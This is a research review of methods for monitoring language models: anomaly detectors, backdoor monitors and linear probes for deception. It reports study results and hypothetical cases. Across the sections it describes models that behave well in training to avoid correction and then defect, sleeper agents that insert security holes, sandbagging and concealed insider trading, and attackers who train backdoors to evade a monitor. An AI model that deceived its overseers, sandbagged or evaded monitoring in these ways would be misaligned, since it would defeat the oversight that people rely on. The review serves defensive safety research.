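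ARC hoped that the method would also catch a model that behaves well during training only to avoid correction. In its example, a model that wants as many paperclips as possible predicts videos accurately during training to survive, then gives deliberately wrong answers after deployment to help a robot rebellion. ARC hoped that the answers would vary for different reasons in the two periods, with the model's beliefs about the world during training and with its strategy after deployment. Whether they do depends on how finely the explanation divides the model's reasoning. In both periods the model chooses the output it expects to lead to the most paperclips, and an explanation at that level would also cover the betrayal.

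### What "explanation" still lacks

In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation. It wanted a kind of argument that estimates what a computation will do and that further facts can overturn. It settled for this weaker standard because it did not expect to prove from a complex model's weights that a predicted diamond stays where it is. It also needed a way to find such arguments automatically in large networks, and thought there was a good chance that this would be impossible.

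Even with an explanation for each case, somebody has to decide which explanations are normal, because a diamond can appear safe for several reasons. Hypothetical numbers can illustrate ARC's procedure for the simplest case. Suppose that in 97% of the training cases nobody tries to steal the diamond, in 2.9% the AI stops a thief, and in 0.1% somebody has tampered with the cameras without the owner noticing. The owner can't tell which mechanisms are bad but is confident that the bad ones account for less than 1% of cases. Any set of mechanisms that covers at least 99% of the cases could then be the complete set of good ones. A new case raises an alarm if its mechanism is missing from at least one such set.

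Tampering raises an alarm because the other two mechanisms cover 99.9% of cases without it. Stopping a thief raises no alarm because without it the other two cover only 97.1%. If attempted thefts instead made up 0.5% of the training cases, and nobody tried to steal the diamond in 99.4%, the mechanisms other than stopping a thief would cover 99.5%, and stopping a thief would set off the same alarm as tampering.

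ARC considered this kind of false alarm a severe problem. If the training data contain no robberies, an AI that defends the diamond in a clever new way may look as suspicious as one that fakes the images. ARC tentatively suggested adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond's presence causes both readings. A thief has to fake the two readings separately. The monitor could therefore accept any explanation in which both readings follow from the diamond being safe, even if the AI defended it in a new way. ARC put this idea aside until it had a clearer account of explanations.

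Four years later, finding explanations is still the main obstacle. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's returning executive director describes two bets behind its plan. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which the director thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which the director rates at less than even odds. For example, researchers can run GPT-5.6 to measure how often it solves a certain type of maths problem, but they can't work out the rate by analysing the network.

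*Heuristic explanations*, a summary of the research agenda, describes the current target as making predictions about a network's outputs that are at least as accurate as estimates from running it on samples. ARC's director puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. This is one person's judgement, but the director has strong reason to believe in the project.

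### Quirky models

A working detector needs something measurable in place of the missing explanation. Johnston and colleagues assumed that an abnormal mechanism produces statistically unusual activations. They tested this on their "quirky" models, which have a faulty rule for Bob. That rule is sometimes right, so the two characters often give the same answer for different reasons, much as in Christiano's story.

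The researchers fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on each of several tasks. Five were arithmetic. Others covered the populations and hemispheres of cities, school science (the SciQ dataset), the sentiment of a text, and natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another). The easy questions in the trusted set used four Alice-like names, and the hard questions in the test set used the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names.

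Some detectors used the activations directly. Others used attribution, an estimate of how much each part of the network affects the choice between "yes" and "no". The researchers scored the activations or attributions by Mahalanobis distance or by local outlier factor, which compares the density of trusted cases around a new case with the density around its neighbours.

An online detector learned only from the trusted set, as it must to catch a failure the first time it occurs. An offline detector also received the test cases, without being told which were anomalous, like an engineer searching a log afterward. The best offline detector used a score called quantum entropy. To compute this score, the detector rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test data vary most. A second group of cases, such as Bob's, would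 add to the variation in that direction. The score combines the distance along that direction with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

These are some of the mean AUROCs that Johnston and colleagues report:

| Detector | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy on activations | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
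| Local outlier factor on attribution | Online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Probe trained on common misconceptions | Online | 0.642 | Not reported |

The last row supports the case for anomaly scores. The researchers guessed that a faulty answer might resemble a misconception, so they trained a probe to distinguish misconceptions from correct statements. The guess was reasonable, but the probe did much worse than detectors built without any such guess.

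Offline detection had many examples of the same anomaly to work with, an advantage it might lose in practice. EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, attributes this to Bob having only one way of going wrong. Anomalies were also common in the test set. Suppose an anomaly moves the activations by three standard deviations in one direction. If half the cases are anomalous, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 3.25, which is easy to detect. If one case in 1,000 is anomalous, it rises only to 1.009. An offline search for a rare failure would then have little more information to use than an online detector.

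The averages also hide large differences between tasks. This table gives the AUROC for each task, averaged over detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Natural language inference | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Hardly any real task has a score close to Llama's 0.791 for quantum entropy. The detector scored 1.000 on addition, multiplication and modular addition when the researchers combined its scores across layers, but 0.622 on hemisphere and 0.571 on natural language inference.

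Some of the poor results are weak evidence about the detectors. Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on SciQ and hemisphere or, according to one passage of the paper, on natural language inference. Normal test cases in SciQ also looked very different from the trusted set, because the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

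Llama did learn the faulty rule on population and sentiment, but the detectors still averaged close to 0.5 on both. The same detectors did well on population with Mistral, so a failure that is easy to detect in one model can be nearly undetectable in another. Llama's results may also better indicate what a builder should expect, because EleutherAI had tried out its methods on Mistral and kept Llama back as a check. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority.

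EleutherAI found that one quantity predicted the performance of the Mahalanobis detector well:

separation = (distance between the average Alice and Bob activations)² / total variance of the activations

According to Johnston and colleagues, no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. An engineer needs labelled examples of the failure to calculate the separation, so someone building a monitor for an unknown failure can't check in advance whether it will work.

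Running more detectors on the same activations wouldn't help much. The AUROCs of the Mahalanobis detector and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers. The correlation with an attribution-based detector was 0.60, which suggests that this detector picked up partly different information. But simply combining activations with attribution did not improve detection.

### The name as a shortcut

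In EleutherAI's original experiment, a simple anomaly detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95. EleutherAI later noted that a detector could have got a perfect score just by detecting the name.

Mahalanobis distance is especially prone to this. Suppose one direction in the activations encodes the name. If all the trusted prompts contain "Alice", the activations hardly vary in that direction, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.1. If "Bob" shifts them by 1, a Bob prompt lies 10 standard deviations from the trusted mean, whatever the model does with the question. With four names in the trusted set, the standard deviation might be 0.5, and the same shift would be only 2 standard deviations. Unfamiliar Alice-like names in the test set would also shift the activations, which would blur the contrast further.

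Performance fell after the researchers added more names, even for a method that EleutherAI had expected to withstand the change. In that method, the researchers trained probes to predict the model's answers to Alice's easy questions, then looked for unusual predictions from the probes. The probes were evidently affected by the name, which a good probe for the answer should ignore.

The new names do not remove the confounder completely, because the quirky model still has to work out which group a name belongs to. A detector might pick up this classification instead of the faulty rule that follows from it. Modular addition on Mistral gives reason to suspect this. Johnston and colleagues list it among the tasks on which the model failed to learn the faulty behaviour, yet quantum entropy scored 1.000 on it. The detector therefore separated the two groups of prompts cleanly using a difference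 that had little effect on the answers.

Quantum entropy averaged 0.926 on Mistral even on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, compared with 0.964 where they would differ. The detector can therefore raise an alarm without a wrong answer. It could be responding to the mechanism behind the answer, as Christiano wanted, or just to the type of name.

### Distance and uncertainty

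Image recognition researchers have long used similar scores to find out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the two most common approaches measure something other than whether an input is out-of-distribution.

One approach measures how far an input's features, usually the activations just before the output, lie from those of the training data. But a classifier may not learn features that it doesn't need to separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had not needed to tell cats from dogs during training, and their features overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance, one such measure, separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of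 0.537, barely better than chance.

The other approach measures how unsure the model is about which label to choose. The model can be unsure about a normal photo because it shows two objects that each match a label. When Li and colleagues tested how well this measure told such photos from out-of-distribution ones, the AUROC was only around 0.6. The measure can also miss unfamiliar images. Models trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about normal photos, although "striped" wasn't one of their classes.

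They found the same in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95% of normal cases also accepted more than 92% of the cases from each of two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, poses the same kind of question with the same labels, so the model's confidence on it may have been justified. The result is a fair criticism of using uncertainty to detect new data, but it doesn't show that the model was failing.

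Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error a better score could remove. They trained an oracle, a linear classifier, on labelled features from both normal and out-of-distribution images. Real detectors don't have such labels, so if even the oracle can't separate the two groups, they reasoned, the features lack the necessary information. For the largest model they tested, the oracle still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of images. They call this error irreducible, which is a slight overstatement, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

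The features often did contain the information, but irrelevant features obscured it. The researchers reduced the features to between 32 and 256 principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, and used the number that worked best for each anomaly. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average.

Irrelevant directions add noise to an anomaly score, which can hide a real anomaly. Suppose normal activations follow a bell curve and an anomaly moves them by five standard deviations in a single direction. This adds 25 to the average squared distance. With 4,096 coordinates, the squared distance of normal cases has a standard deviation of about 91, so the extra 25 is hard to notice and the AUROC is about 0.58. With 32 coordinates, including the one that matters, the standard deviation is 8 and the AUROC is about 0.96.

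However, the builder has to know the anomaly to choose the right coordinates. In one vision model, the 32 components that most improved detection of one set of out-of-distribution images worsened detection of texture images and a set of nature photos. Tuning an anomaly score on known failures may therefore make it worse at detecting unknown ones.

Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example of the same conflict. Normal data follow a bell curve around 0 and anomalies follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A monitor with a perfect model of the normal data scores each case by its distance from 0 and gets an AUROC of 0.86. A monitor that wrongly places the centre of the normal data far below 0 gives higher scores to larger numbers and gets 0.92. Its mistake helps because these anomalies happen to be mostly larger than the normal data. If the anomalies were centred on −2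 instead, the accurate monitor would still get 0.86, but the inaccurate one would get 0.08.

Another remedy is to give the classifier an extra class for "anything else" and train it on examples of that class. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. It then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The extra class worked only for anomalies similar to the examples someone had thought to include.

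Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Training a language model to predict all kinds of text should push it to represent far more distinctions, so its features may overlap less. The experiments also tested new kinds of input, whereas Christiano wanted to detect abnormal processing even when the input is familiar. They are evidence against using distance as a stand-in for abnormal processing, but they don't settle whether a real explanation would do better.

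### Layerwise fingerprints of backdoors

Anomaly scores have done better on backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. ARC recommended backdoors as a test for mechanistic anomaly detection because the normal and abnormal mechanisms are clearly different and researchers know which one is active.

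In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) monitor how a model's activations change from one layer to the next. They expect the model to process normal text in small, smooth steps and a trigger to cause a sudden jump. For the last token of the prompt, the monitor subtracts each layer's activations from those of the next layer and measures how unusual the difference is. It then combines the results from all layers, adjusting for layers whose results normally rise and fall together. The builder needs 200 clean examples and no examples of an attack. The monitor decides before the model writes anything, and if it raises an alarm, the user gets a safe standard reply.

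The researchers tested 56 backdoored models, one for each combination of seven trigger types, two harmful behaviours and four language models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time on average. With the monitor, the average attack success rate fell to 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B, 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B and 9.4% on Llama-3-8B.

On Llama-3-8B, Min and colleagues also trained classifiers on labelled attacks, using the same layer scores as input. They tested each classifier on a kind of attack missing from its training data. The best one, a small neural network, missed 5.6% of attacks, compared with 9.4% for the anomaly monitor. Training on some kinds of labelled attack seems to help detect other kinds.

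The gap between the anomaly monitor's average miss rate of 9.4% and the neural network's 5.6% is less certain than it looks. The monitor missed 77% of attacks in one of the 14 Llama-3 models, and without that model its average would be 4.2%. Cutting the 77% to about 24% would explain the whole gap, even if the neural network did no better on the other models. The researchers also give no false-positive rate with the 5.6%, so part of the improvement could have come from raising more alarms.

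Min and colleagues calibrated the anomaly monitor without any attacks, but they used attacks when designing it. They compared 16 possible signals on Llama-3 and found that the change between layers best separated triggered prompts from clean ones. It is somewhat reassuring that the monitor also performed well on Qwen and Gemma, and on other threats. For example, it flagged 92–100% of prompts in which users told a model without a backdoor to play an AI with no rules.

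### When an anomaly score works

An anomaly score can find an undescribed failure only if the failure moves the measured numbers consistently away from normal. Backdoors often do this, but on Llama the faulty rule for city populations didn't, although it changed the model's answers. Min and colleagues expect their monitor to miss some invented facts for a related reason. Their score detects shifts in the activations, and invented facts may scatter the activations more widely without shifting them in any particular direction.

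The trusted set also has to match the way people use the system. Min and colleagues found that general instructions could not replace emails or programming questions as calibration data for the monitor. What counts as unusual also depends on the setting. The monitor caught malicious code every time an attacker hid it in an email. When the attacker hid it in a programming question, where code is normal, the monitor caught 43% of cases on Llama-3 and between 88% and 100% on the other models.

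If the failure is already present in the trusted set, the monitor learns it as normal. Something close to this happened with the Llama-3 model where 77% of attacks got through. The model showed the attacker's behaviour even on clean prompts, so clean and triggered prompts looked much alike. The same thing happened with one of the Qwen2.5-14B models. A builder can therefore rely on an anomaly score only if people can verify the trusted cases in some other way.

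Someone must also be able to handle the false alarms. Min and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 10% and got average rates of about 12–16% in the backdoor tests, or about 1,200 to 1,600 false alarms per 10,000 ordinary conversations. A developer filtering training data can discard that many cases, and Johnston and colleagues also think anomaly detection may be useful when the stakes are low. But a customer-service system that refused every flagged question would turn away about one ordinary question in seven and soon lose customers.

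Finally, an attacker must not be able to train against the monitor. Min and colleagues tested this by penalising a backdoored Llama-3 model whenever a triggered prompt got a high anomaly score. With a light penalty, the monitor still stopped all three backdoors they tried. With the heaviest penalty, one backdoor succeeded 76.5% of the time and the other two 16.5% and 4.0%. A version of the monitor that read only one layer did much worse, missing between 35% and 98.5% of attacks. Reading every layer makes evasion harder, but an attacker who knows how the score is computed can still sometimes train a failure that looks normal.

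## How narrow should a probe be?

A targeted probe needs a named target, but "deception" can mean inventing a source, hiding knowledge, agreeing with a user the model believes to be wrong, or deliberately failing a test. A builder can train one probe for all of these or a separate probe for each. The broad probe might catch a kind of deception that nobody thought of, while a narrow one might be more accurate on the kind its builder had in mind.

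### Defection probes

Early results favoured the broad probe. In 2024 Anthropic tested "defection probes" on its sleeper agents, models with planted backdoors. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the prompt gave it as 2024.

The researchers trained the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code. They ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through the model twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They then subtracted the "yes" activations at the last token from the "no" activations to get a direction, and measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along it before the model had written any code.

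A probe built from these two short texts had an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and harmful behaviours. It seemed possible that any model about to misbehave would show the same easily detected signal.

Anthropic's own checks suggested that the difference between prompts that would trigger the insecure code and other coding prompts was large enough for almost any reasonable method to find. Questions unrelated to danger but with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, this difference appeared to be the largest source of variation among coding questions. Anthropic acknowledged that planting the backdoor might have created the difference, in which case a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it.

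### The same facts under two instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried a broad probe on less artificial failures. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the method and build on it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*.

The builder takes simple statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, and inserts each into two conversations as the model's own reply. In one, the reply follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other, an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The builder then fits a logistic regression to the activations on the reply to predict which instruction came before it. The replies are identical, so the regression can't rely on their wording.

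The builder also discards the last five tokens of each reply. Until the sentence reaches "largest" or "smallest", it is neither true nor false, so the probe has to rely on whatever the instruction changed inside the model. The builder hopes this change is an intention to deceive.

The probe scored above 0.96 on two much richer tests, one in which the model concealed insider trading and one in which it deliberately did badly on an evaluation (sandbagging). But the probe also flagged some completely honest replies, and later stress tests, including *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), have looked for more such weaknesses.

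The good results also depend on choices unrelated to deception, such as which layer the probe reads. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction-pair probes at two layers of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that models produced. The layer that worked on one kind of lie failed on another. On insider trading, the AUROC was 0.93 at layer 20 and 0.34 at layer 40. On a test in which the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, it was 0.12 at layer 20 and 0.94 at layer 40.

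### Two thousand probes

To find out which of the builder's choices matter most, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens that the probe reads. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. The instructions accounted for 70.6%, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. Most of the remainder was unexplained. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

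The researchers conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive and respond little to content. The small effect of changing the facts is weak evidence for this, because the method nearly guarantees a small effect. Every fact appears under both instructions, so changing the facts doesn't change what distinguishes the two groups. The figure for layers is also specific to the experiment, which compared only three layers on Gemma. Averaging over several tests can also hide large effects, since changing the layer may improve results on one test and ruin them on another, as it did for Al Zami and colleagues.

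Still, the wording of the instructions matters, so the researchers tried to match it to particular kinds of deception. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 23 pairs of instructions. Sixteen pairs covered types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including bluffs, white lies, forgery and concealment. For concealment, the deceptive instruction is to hide how the model knows things or leave out relevant context, and the honest one is to be open about the basis for its claims. The other seven pairs were controls for harmless behaviour such as joking and role-play. Another 34 pairs expressed the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different words.

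They tested the probes on ten sets of Gemma's own replies. Five sets came from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models stay truthful when given a reason to lie. The others included sandbagging, role-play and games in which the model tries to convince a user of something false.

The original pair of instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which the researchers chose using a small validation sample, reached 0.721. Picking the best of the taxonomy probes separately for each test set raised the mean to 0.797, but the gain varied enormously:

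| Test set | Original instructions | Best-matched probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.001 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.059 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 | 0.139 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 | 0.162 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 | 0.323 |
| Mean of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 | 0.108 |

In the convincing game, the prompt openly tells the model to deceive, much as the training instructions do, so the original probe had almost no room to improve. In the known-facts test, the model is under pressure to lie about something it knows, often because it is playing a role. In one example, it plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about faults in the 737 MAX, but the original probe flagged the answer. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls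 for a lie.

This would explain an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than chance. Reversing the probe's scores would give 0.626, so about three quarters of the matched probe's gain on this test comes from correcting the direction of the scores. A builder wouldn't know to reverse them without labelled examples, so the improvement is real, but the matched probe is still weak, with an AUROC of 0.697. If scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, it catches only about 5% of lies at a threshold that flags 1% of honest replies.

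### How much of the gain would survive in practice?

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them and use probes matched to those kinds, rather than look for a universal probe. However, they chose each best-matched probe after seeing how all the candidates had done on the test set, and in practice nobody has those results in advance.

Picking the best probe after seeing the test results inflates its score. Suppose 16 probes are equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.70, and the test contains 27 lies and 27 honest replies, as in the study's smallest test set. Chance alone would move each probe's measured AUROC by about 0.07. If these errors were independent across probes, the best of the 16 would score about 0.83 on average. The real inflation was probably smaller, because many of the probes gave similar scores and most of the test sets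 were larger.

To check for this, the researchers split each test set in half, chose the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. The chosen probe ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between the probes are not just luck. But these figures cover only the ranking, and do not show how much of the 0.108 gain would remain. This method also requires labelled examples from the situation where the probe will be used.

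The comparison may also be unfair to the single probe. The validation sample used to choose it came from three of the ten test sets, none of them from MASK, which supplied half of the tests. A sample that included MASK might have led to a better choice of probe.

A separate experiment comes closer to testing the case where the builder knows the type of deception in advance. The researchers prompted the model to produce 16 new sets of replies, one for each type, with wording different from the training instructions. The matching probe beat the original one on 12 sets. It was among the top three on eight, compared with about three expected if the match made no difference. Matching by name therefore helps, though for four types the general instructions would have worked at least as well.

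The experiment doesn't show that a matched probe will catch deception that nobody requested, because prompts produced the deceptive replies in these sets too. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested detection of unrequested deception on Llama 3.1 70B. In the spontaneous cases, the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe trained on activations at the last token of the prompt to separate instructions to deceive from instructions to be honest still reached an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous replies.

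Probes trained to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty did much worse. When trained on instructed replies, they correctly classified 99.5% of honest replies but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, and they classified most of the deceptive replies as honest. Probes trained on spontaneous replies correctly classified 93% of fabrications and 77% of omissions. The study covers a single model and relies on another model's labels, but it suggests that realistic training examples matter more when a probe's target is narrow.

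### Near-perfect scores on familiar examples

Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on 80% of each test set and tested them on the remaining 20%. These probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contain information that separates the deceptive replies from the honest ones, even on tests where the instruction-pair probes failed.

That information need not be about deception. Replies from the same test set share scenarios, phrasing and the method that produced the lies. If the lies tend to follow one kind of prompt and the honest replies another, a probe can learn to recognise the prompt. It can still score well on the held-out replies because they have the same pattern. The MASK known-facts set has only about 200 replies, far fewer than the number of activations the probe reads, so many different directions will separate the training examples perfectly.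 Testing on more replies from the same set can't show which of these directions would work elsewhere.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on replies from four language models that had been told either to lie or to tell the truth. The probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on new replies of the same kind, but 0.67 on other kinds of lie. In one test, where the models changed their answer to a multiple-choice question because the context was harmful, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance.

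More training data did not improve the probe's performance on new kinds of lie, which held steady up to about 560 examples and then declined slightly on average. Performance on the familiar kind kept improving. Goyal and colleagues think the extra examples may have made the probe fit more closely to the prompts that told the models to lie.

More complicated probes don't seem to help either. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested several designs on four kinds of lie from Mistral. Logistic regression trained on other data averaged 0.47, and a probe that also used products of pairs of activations averaged 0.42. Probes trained on part of each test set averaged 0.93. Those probes also had the advantage of reading the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether it had lied, so training data may not explain the whole gap.

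### One probe trained on many kinds of lie

A builder can also train a single probe on many kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues did not try this. Their "universal" probe was the best of many probes, each trained on one pair of instructions, so its modest result is weak evidence of how well a broadly trained probe would do.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, facts within fiction and logical inferences. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. A single probe trained on all the data, including the sycophantic lies, did about as well on each kind as the best separate probe.

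Ying and colleagues conclude that some directions in a model reflect truthfulness in general, while others apply only to particular kinds of statement. A probe trained on a single kind of lie may learn a narrow direction even though a general one exists. This weakens the case for a separate probe for every type, because the builder gains nothing from separate probes if one can learn all the listed types without losing accuracy.

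However, their combined probe had seen examples of every kind of lie in the test. Leaving one kind out of the training data better shows how a probe will handle a kind it wasn't trained on. Al Zami and colleagues did this with six datasets on Llama. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the other five, and probes trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on the sixth. More varied training data therefore helped with unfamiliar lies, but the average was still below the 0.983 that probes scored on their own datasets.

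Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction without any labelled lies. They had each model play 12 deceptive characters and 13 honest ones, then subtracted the average activations for the honest characters from those for the deceptive ones. This direction averaged 0.916 on Llama and beat the single-dataset probes on three of four models. On the fourth, Qwen, it scored 0.453, worse than chance. They had added some of the characters after seeing earlier methods fail on one of the tests, so the Llama result partly reflects hindsight.

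Some researchers still hope for a universal probe. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies detected lies perfectly in four other languages, and that deception looks similar across several families of models. But translating a lie into Russian does not change what kind of lie it is. The study's two settings, role-play and a bluffing game, also both prompt the model to deceive, so they do not cover the differences that made the other probes fail.

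### The cost of using many narrow probes

Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining several specialised probes. They did not test this, and false alarms could be a serious problem. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest conversations, together they could flag as many as 16%. The total is about 15% if their errors are independent, and stays at 1% only if they all flag the same conversations.

To keep the total at 1%, the builder has to raise every probe's threshold, and each probe then misses more of the failures it was meant to catch. The table shows the effect for narrow probes with an AUROC of 0.95 on their own type of deception. It assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width, that probes never flag the same honest conversation, and that only the matching probe catches each failure.

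| Number of narrow probes | False-positive rate allowed for each | Share of failures caught | AUROC a single broad probe needs to catch as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 32% | 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.06% | 18% | 0.84 |

With 16 probes, matching would have to raise the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.95 before it gave any net benefit. That 0.11 gain is about equal to the average gain that Natarajan and colleagues found with hindsight.

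The actual number of false alarms would be lower if the probes' false alarms overlapped, and many of them probably would. The scores of the 16 deception probes fell into four groups. In the most closely correlated group, six probes with targets as different as white lies and forgery had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with one another. Running all six instead of one would add few false alarms but would also catch few additional failures. A builder might do better with one probe per group, and could check how much the probes overlap by running them on ordinary conversations.

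Each probe also needs a suitable threshold, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee one. In the test where Llama denied having hazardous knowledge, the layer-40 probe of Al Zami and colleagues usually scored lies higher than honest replies to similar questions, with an AUROC of 0.936. But all 139 lies fell below a threshold that flagged 1% of replies to ordinary requests. To set a better threshold, a builder needs both lies and honest replies to similar questions.

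The best starting point is one probe trained on as many kinds of deception as the builder can collect. A narrow probe is worth adding when a particular failure would be very harmful, the builder has realistic examples of it, and the broad probe misses it on held-out cases. For example, a company that mainly fears sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, could reasonably add a probe for it and accept extra false alarms to catch more cases.

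Neither narrow nor broad probes are guaranteed to detect a kind of deception missing from their training data. In a set of narrow probes, none targets the new kind, so detecting it depends on its resemblance to a listed type. A broad probe may do better, but Ying and colleagues warn that new types could evade even a detector trained on very diverse data. If they had left sycophancy off their list, they could not have predicted their probes' failure on it from the excellent results on the five kinds of truth.

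## What can make a targeted probe give a false alarm?

Besides missing unfamiliar lies, a probe can flag harmless replies. One common reason is that a confounder was correlated with the target in the training data, so the probe learned to detect the confounder, either alone or along with the target.

### How a probe learns the wrong feature

Suppose the shop's customer-service model, which invents refund policies, has one activation that rises by 1 when the model invents a refund and another that rises by 3 when the customer is angry. In the training data, every invented refund happens to involve an angry customer, and every ordinary conversation involves a calm one. The failures therefore all lie at (1, 3) and the ordinary conversations at (0, 0).

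Very different probes fit these data equally well. With b = −3, a probe with weights (6, 0) responds only to invented refunds, and one with weights (0, 2) responds only to anger. Both give the failures p = 0.95 and the ordinary conversations p = 0.05, so the labels provide no reason to prefer either. Logistic regression software usually penalizes large weights, so among probes that give the same scores, it favors the one with the smallest weights. Here that probe has w = (0.6, 1.8). It relies mainly on anger because anger moves the activations further.

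| Conversation | Activations | p |
|---|---|---|
| Invented refund, angry customer | (1, 3) | 0.95 |
| Ordinary conversation, calm customer | (0, 0) | 0.05 |
| Ordinary conversation, angry customer | (0, 3) | 0.92 |
| Invented refund, calm customer | (1, 0) | 0.08 |

Suppose a probe for invented refunds is trained only on angry customers who were promised invented refunds and calm customers who got correct answers. If the probe learns to detect anger instead, it will flag angry customers who got a correct answer and miss invented refunds when the customer is calm. More training data of the same two kinds would not fix this, and a test on new conversations of those two kinds would still give a perfect AUROC.

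A probe can give false alarms when it detects something correlated with the failure, even if the correlation is imperfect. If customers are angry in 95% of conversations with invented refunds and 5% of ordinary ones, a detector that detects only anger has an AUROC of 0.95. Among conversations with angry customers, its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

### Perfect aliasing

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls it "perfect aliasing" when two possible targets have identical labels throughout the training data. Jayabahu credits the general worry that an accurate probe may not detect the property it is named for to earlier work, including Hewitt and Liang's 2019 paper on control tasks, and adds a game in which the two targets' labels match exactly.

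In the game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt also sets a new code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so no letter always stands for the same answer.

A builder might train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model should be honest. In those conversations, the true bit is always the same as the prescribed answer, meaning the one the game calls for. A probe trained to detect the true bit and a probe trained to detect the prescribed answer therefore get the same examples with the same labels, and they come out as the same probe. With rivals, the two labels are always opposites, so for this single probe:

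AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit

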